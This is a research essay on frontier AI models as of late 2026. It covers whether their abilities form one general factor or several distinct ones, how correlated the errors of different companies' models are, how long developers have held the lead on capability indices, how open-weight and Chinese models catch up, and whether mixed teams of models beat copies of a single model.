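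His other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average was −0.24. But that component is nearly an average of the five scores, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever they measure. The positive correlations that remained are more informative, such as 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming.

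*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) covers 34 models from ten developers and avoids much of the pooling problem because 29 of them were released in 2025 or later. Their scores on a programming benchmark and a science benchmark had a correlation of 0.72, so science scores account for about half of the variation in programming scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

For each developer with at least four models in the sample, the correlation among its models was above 0.87. One explanation is that each company has its own balance between programming and science, which stays much the same as its models improve. But a company also releases its models one after another, so the effect of time may be stronger within companies than between them.

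### What the general factor measures

A strong general factor could mean that AI has a general ability, or that test designers are measuring the same thing repeatedly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis, a method similar to principal component analysis, of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. The paper concludes that many of these benchmarks overlap, and proposes more distinct tests of basic mental skills.

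The factor may also partly measure model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns adjusted for each model's number of parameters. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a sample with a wide range of sizes exaggerates the agreement between tasks, as does one with a wide range of dates.

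Kearns then compared several ways of extracting abilities from the scores. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. A new method that included model size found two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller one with 14. The new method also stretched the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, and this probably split the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. An analysis that stretched the scale without including size found almost the same three factors. The number of abilities found in the data thus depends partly on whether a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as more progress than a rise from 50 to 55.

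A 2026 extension of Epoch's index replaces the single score with separate scores for abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and an older style of question-answering. It is much better than a single scale at predicting scores withheld from it. Leading models score higher than every group of people on science, but lower than every group except average people on abstract puzzles.

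This is strong evidence that AI and people have differently shaped profiles, but it is less informative about how AI models differ from one another. The scores also cover only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of a benchmark with a model or human group. Without added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

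### One underlying ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the strong general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all and the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look almost the same in both worlds.

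Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be better evidence, though such data could also improve performance on other tasks.

A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. General capability would predict the results well in the deep world and poorly in the contingent world. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of test towards the contingent answer.

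A test close to this one took place in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on it, up from the previous record of 7.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, attributed the gain to better reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than it on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

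Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained the model for such games without using the actual ones. If so, the result favours the contingent world, though a single unfamiliar game is weak evidence.

In the contingent world, a model's profile of abilities depends on what its developer pays for. Developers with different priorities would produce different profiles, but two rich developers that each paid for everything would end up with similar ones.

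### Contrasts between the leading models in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

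Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The choice of setup made a difference of about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two companies' models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar case from July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the official software, which discarded its reasoning after each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the model scored 38.3 per cent, higher than Opus 5's official score. Customers use a model together with its surrounding software, so the adapted setup may be closer to what they get, but neither result settles how the models rank.

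Models differ more in what they do when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often, when a model fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and, for two Google models, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

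These rates do not show which model makes the fewest mistakes overall. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest, giving about six wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, giving between six and seven. Someone checking legal citations may still prefer the second system, because it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise get the question wrong. This difference could be short-lived, since a developer might be able to change how often a model guesses without improving its knowledge.

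Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which make it easier to compare models' ability profiles. Epoch explains that a model scoring 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. It cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field. The general index could therefore underrate the kind of system on which the forecast of different strengths depends.

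### Weaknesses that every company's models share

Several AGI systems could compensate for one another's weaknesses only if those weaknesses differed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from more than one company failed both questions.

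The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be correct consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. If no company's model interprets images reliably, having models from more companies does not make up for that weakness.

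Models fail at easy tasks more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because each family of questions began with one that at least one of five earlier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had answered incorrectly. However, the selection did not require models from several companies to fail on the same question.

Models can share a weakness without failing on exactly the same problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while people solved 96.1 per cent on average. Different models tended to solve different problems, but this could be luck rather than a sign of different strengths, because each model solved so few. If GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had each solved problems at random, they would have had only about 0.3 successes in common on average.

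### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Two systems with the same ability profile may still fail on different questions, so one can be useful for checking the other. Shared errors could also matter in a conflict, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs with different vulnerabilities to be harder to defeat as a group. Wrong answers to exam questions give some indication of whether systems from different makers think differently, although these errors are not security vulnerabilities.

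*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Looking only at errors excludes the many questions on which two accurate models agree because both are right.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
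| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

On the HELM data, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. When one of the models was more accurate by one standard deviation, agreement rose by more than 5 points. The most accurate models therefore tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer keys may be part of the reason. If the official answer is wrong, two excellent models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

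Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications in which each employer interviews the top quarter of candidates. If 20 employers ranked candidates independently and at random, 0.3 per cent of candidates would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Good judges should agree to some extent about who is qualified, so shared mistakes don't explain all of that increase.

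More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong on 8 of 100 questions would both be wrong on nearly five, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent.

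Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average error correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much separate evidence as about 1.4 independent ones. The formula does not measure how accurate the judges are when they vote, or whether combining models improves results.

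The company that made a model hardly mattered in this experiment. Among the six frontier judges, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, but this was partly because the small models were much less accurate and failed on questions that were easy for the frontier models.

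Different models can still vary more in their errors than copies of one model do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models are worth only 1.65.

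The overlap looks even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is uneven. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the questions.

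### How difficulty can look like similarity

Most of these measurements have the same problem, which is that two models can agree more often than expected just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right. Each is right half the time overall, so a simple calculation predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 50 per cent of questions. They will in fact do so on 82 per cent, even if all they have in common is that both do worse on hard questions.

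*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. When the new analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in a sample shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' answers appeared to have almost nothing in common beyond what question difficulty explained. The similarity among them became visible as the team added other companies' models. The team could not tell whether the models on the Helm leaderboard were independent or so alike that the similarity didn't show in the data.

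Hossain and colleagues ran a related check that used the small open-weight judges to estimate each question's difficulty. After accounting for difficulty, the correlation among frontier judges barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. This makes question difficulty a less likely explanation for the correlation on these datasets, though questions that are hard for small models may not be hard for frontier models.

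*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored ten models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from the standard it set. The deviations of most models were closely correlated, with an average of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. This conflicts with the pattern of better models erring more alike, and suggests that whether they do depends on the kind of task.

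### Whether they write alike

Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so models have more room to differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured similarity with an embedding, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models' responses was 71 to 82 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

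For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 10 to 20 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two descriptions of a phone case will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas and found that half of those pairs had similarities above roughly 70 per cent, which makes the figures from Jiang and colleagues look much less remarkable.

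Some of the effect remains, since pairs from the original study exceeded 80 per cent similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Metaphors about time were among the least varied of those for the 12 subjects they tried. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen a river.

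Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied. Models that give the same answer by default may therefore be able to give quite different ones, and a company could make its model sound distinctive without giving it new abilities.

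## Records of how long any developer has stayed ahead

The forecast's third claim, that no system dominates for long, is the easiest to compare with events. Competition between large language models goes back only to about 2023, but several organisations have tracked who was ahead and by how much.

### Time at the top of Epoch's index

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

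Claude Fable 5.2 has set a new record since those figures came out. It scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At least three models held the record between June and November.

On the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is about one point every 26 days. At that rate, Fable 5.2's lead over Astra equals about four months of progress. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only one point when it took the record in June, ProPakistani reported.

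A one-point lead may not be real. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from about 156 to 167. Under a revised method, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra only a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, even though Astra has the higher score. Some of the 17 changes at the top were probably ties in which one model happened to score higher.

Companies also stay ahead for longer than their models. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in early March and GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it seven weeks later. Fable 5 overtook that model after about seven more weeks, so OpenAI had led for three months with two models. Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts 12 changes of leading company between GPT-4 and the score of 174. Excluding GPT-4's year, a company's lead lasted roughly three months on average.

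Even these figures do not measure how far behind the second company is. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and each releases a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. The lead would change hands every two months, although neither company is really ahead. Short leads show that rivals are close, but how long a lead lasts depends partly on release schedules.

GPT-4's year-long lead is harder to explain that way, because no competitor released anything better during that time. It is also the best example of a long lead that did not become permanent. But GPT-4 could do very little AI research by itself, so its lead is not evidence of what would happen if the leading model could build its own successor.

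### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

A follower's lag is the time since the leaders reached its current level. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag on 3 December 2026, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to score at least as high, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

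Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Measuring the lag on a single date can therefore make followers look closer or further behind than they usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives a lag of four months. Its test for catching up is lenient. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the stricter figure seems closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

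Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

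The lag of open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks has shrunk, but less than some headlines suggest. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for models from 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a separate Epoch cyber index and places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, near the top of the four-to-seven-month range.

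| Follower | Lag | When measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, generous test | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, stricter test | 6 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models | 7 months on average | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
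| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | November 2026 | Barry |

Scores on public tests can make the gap look much smaller. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind the best American one, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A few points near the top of a test can take months to gain, so a 3 per cent gap does not imply a short lag.

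Private test questions are harder for developers to prepare for. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October so that 60 per cent of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also replaced several of the tests, so the private material may not explain all of the increase. Epoch warns that open-weight developers seem to optimise harder for public benchmarks.

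A follower's lag can be much longer in hacking than in web design, as tests of Kimi K3 show. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exercises that involved exploiting browser flaws, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

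*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Raschka's measurement a week later still put the lag at about three months.

### How followers catch up

Followers get some of their progress from published work. Most Chinese labs release their code and weights, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this lets them innovate close to the frontier despite having much less computing power. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A lab that adopts another's design can avoid repeating the other's failed experiments. But the best American models are closed, so this sharing probably helps followers keep up with one another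 more than it shows them what the leaders are doing.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks people make too much of cases like Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who both returned to China from the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Her figures don't cover moves between American companies, which could help American followers more.

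A quicker method is distillation, in which the follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower pays for the answers but not for the research behind them. *A week of new models* reports that in April 2026 a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

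The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's uneven results. Public versions of American models have safeguards that block many requests for help with hacking, so a follower could collect plenty of examples of good web design from them but few of successful attacks. This is plausible, though Moonshot could also have spent more effort on web design.

Leaders can make copying harder by detecting suspicious customers and hiding the model's reasoning, so that followers see only its answers. Distillation also involves a delay, because followers can't collect a model's answers until they have access to it.

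The same access could matter more once AI does research. Suppose a leader builds model 1, uses it to help build model 2, and uses that to help build model 3. If the leader then sells access to model 3, a rival can use it to help build a fourth model without having paid for the first two. On this view, recursive self-improvement would help fast followers as well as the leader, and a follower might pull ahead because it had spent less.

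The leader can respond by keeping its best model to itself. If it finishes a new model every three months and releases each one six months later, outsiders always work with a model two generations old. It could also limit how much outsiders use the model, or sell only weaker and more specialised versions. Even with full access, the rival would need its own chips and a good model of its own to start from.

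However, a leader that withholds a model gives up sales, and customers may go to a competitor that does release its best work. Secrecy can also fail. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access to only about forty vetted partners, but *A week of new models* reports that an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement, using a contractor's credentials. The group gained use of the model, whereas someone who stole the weights could run it on their own computers and continue training it.

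### Leads that public rankings miss

Public rankings cover the models that companies have chosen to release. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included a restricted model, Mythos Preview, for comparison, so they show how much difference one such model can make. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | Mythos Preview (restricted) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
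| Exploiting browser flaws | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Security puzzles | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 41.7 |

Among public models only, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beats Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on all three tasks. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic leads on two of them. OpenAI may also have had a better unreleased model, so even this comparison doesn't establish which company was ahead.

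PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has since restricted its own GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

In the autumn of 2026 both companies also announced mathematical results from models that the public could not use. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), dated 5 October, refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The work started from a proof by an internal Anthropic model. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

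Something similar happened in December. On the 2nd, Anthropic posted an internal model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. Two days later, OpenAI followed with an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

Anyone who ranked the companies by their public models would have missed all of this. The timing suggests neither company was very far behind the other in mathematics, but it is weaker evidence than a test because the models worked on different problems and each company decided what to announce and when. A company might also get a better result from an equally good model by running it for longer.

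Companies hold models back for different lengths of time, which can reverse the apparent order. Suppose company A releases each model one month after finishing it, and company B waits four months. If B's model comes out two months after an equally good one from A, B looks two months behind but actually finished a month earlier. With delays of this size, a public lead of seven weeks is weak evidence of who is ahead inside the laboratories. Scores on public tests are also close. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57.

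Hidden models affect the measured lag of open-weight developers more predictably. Open-weight developers publish their best work sooner or later, but closed developers may not, so the measured lag is probably too short. Raschka and Epoch both point out that the leading companies may have had stronger models than the ones available for testing.

### How few companies are competing

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google came next with 50 points. By late November Meta was also ahead of every Chinese developer, according to Tom's Hardware. These four companies and a few Chinese labs account for most of the competition near the top.

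Among the leading developers, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet announced in October that more than a billion people a month use Google's Gemini app. Anthropic's revenue has grown the most strikingly, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

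Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments this large keep out competitors who cannot raise similar sums. They also put pressure on the company to sell access to good models, which makes it more expensive to keep them secret for long.

All these companies depend on a small number of chip suppliers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. Google designs its own chips but relies on Broadcom to produce them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter.

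A chip shortage can hold back all the developers at once, and governments can decide who gets the chips. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips. DeepSeek has begun to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers by training its V4 model on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

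Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, argued in 2026 that the market may become more fragmented and multipolar. It gives four reasons:

- Military spending is creating demand for AI in places such as the European Union, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine.
- AI companies are working more closely with their own governments, which makes other countries distrust them.
- Many governments want technology they control, even if it costs more or works less well.
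- Investors may lose patience with spending on the most advanced models, which would favour cheaper, open ones.

The last two could help smaller developers find customers without bringing them nearer to the frontier. Chatham House distinguishes the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better at spreading and using AI. It also accepts that governments might rescue the largest companies if investment fell, which would preserve the present concentration. It calls its conclusions speculative.

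### Why short leads may not last

Until now, people have done most of the research behind new models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that people remain central but estimates that its agents can complete a growing share of research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of writing code for running models.

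If agents take over most of the research, followers could lose several of their ways of catching up. An agent does not leave for a rival or publish a paper to advance its career. A company that gets most of its progress from its own model also has more to gain from keeping that model private, which would prevent distillation. Progress would then depend more on how many chips a company has for running agents, and the leaders have more chips than most of their followers.

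As in the growth models, faster progress would also turn the same lag into a larger gap in ability. At 14 index points a year, a developer four months behind is about 5 points behind. If progress became five times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 23 points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Any further growth in the gap would depend on whether each improvement sped up the next.

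So far there is little sign of one company pulling far ahead of the rest. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Anthropic and OpenAI both have strong research agents, so automating research could put both companies far ahead of everyone else while leaving them close to each other.

The leaders might also choose to use up their lead by slowing down. Qian explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep their advantage over China as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. If American companies slowed down by six months and their Chinese competitors did not, a six-month lead would disappear even though the Chinese companies had become no faster.

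## Experiments that combine different AI systems

Rankings compare AI systems one at a time. If the systems have different strengths, a mixed team should beat several copies of the best one. Researchers have run versions of this comparison with many models since early 2025, and mixed teams have won less often than this argument implies.

### Voting, routing, debate and orchestration

The simplest way to combine models is to have each one answer the same question and take the most common answer. A router predicts which model is most likely to solve a task and sends the task only to that model. In a debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds, before a final vote. An orchestrator model splits a job into subtasks, assigns them to other models and combines the results.

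How much a team can gain depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three systems are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, so a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. All three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent, so a perfect router, which always picks a system that is right if there is one, would score 99.2 per cent. If the three systems always make the same mistakes, majority voting and perfect routing both score 80 per cent.

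| How the errors are related | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Independent | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| No two systems wrong on the same question | 100% | 100% |

The calculation uses the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models judging answers. It assumes that the systems are all right or all wrong together on 56 per cent of questions and err independently on the rest.

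Copies of one model can also correct mistakes by voting, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. A fair test therefore gives the single model as many attempts as the team, or as much money. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, mostly of teams built from one model. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the model could vote over several answers of its own. Teams failed to beat a single model with several answers or matched resources in 74 per cent of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so that percentage may understate how well teams perform across the field.

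### Mixed teams against copies of one model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which one model reads six drafts and writes a final answer. When six different open-weight models each wrote a draft, the final answers had a win rate of 59.1 per cent against GPT-4's reference answers, as judged by another AI. The best of the six models scored 53.1 per cent alone, but when it wrote all six drafts, the final answers' win rate rose to 65.7 per cent. The weakest model scored only 25.4 per cent alone, so using different models also meant including much worse drafts.

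The same team also tested three small models that specialised in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each subject, six drafts from the best model for that subject scored higher than all 13 mixtures. Choosing a different model for each subject still uses the models' different strengths, however. On a test that combined the subjects, two mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

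*When Agents Disagree* (2026) objects that neither side in this dispute varied how the team reaches its final answer. Both had a model blend the drafts, rather than also testing a judge that picks the best one. The choice could matter a great deal. If three independent systems are each right 80 per cent of the time, a perfect judge would give a correct answer 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a judge that picked at random.

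*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for mixing models. The study used three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven tests. Two voting agents that differed in both model and instructions were right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for 16 identical agents. When only the models differed, it took four agents to match the 16 identical ones.

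However, the figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, each made up of copies of one model. If the three teams scored 80, 60 and 55, the average would be 65. A mixed team that scored 70 would beat that average but score 10 points less than the team of copies of the best model.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, separated the effect of mixing models from the effect of letting them talk. They had 80 teams of three different small models debate for three rounds. They compared each debate, which produced nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4 per cent and the votes 89.4 per cent, and the gap was about the same on a second set of problems.

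Debate corrected some mistakes. When the majority was wrong in the first round, teams of different models overturned it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for teams using a single model. But simply collecting more independent answers worked at least as well as debate.

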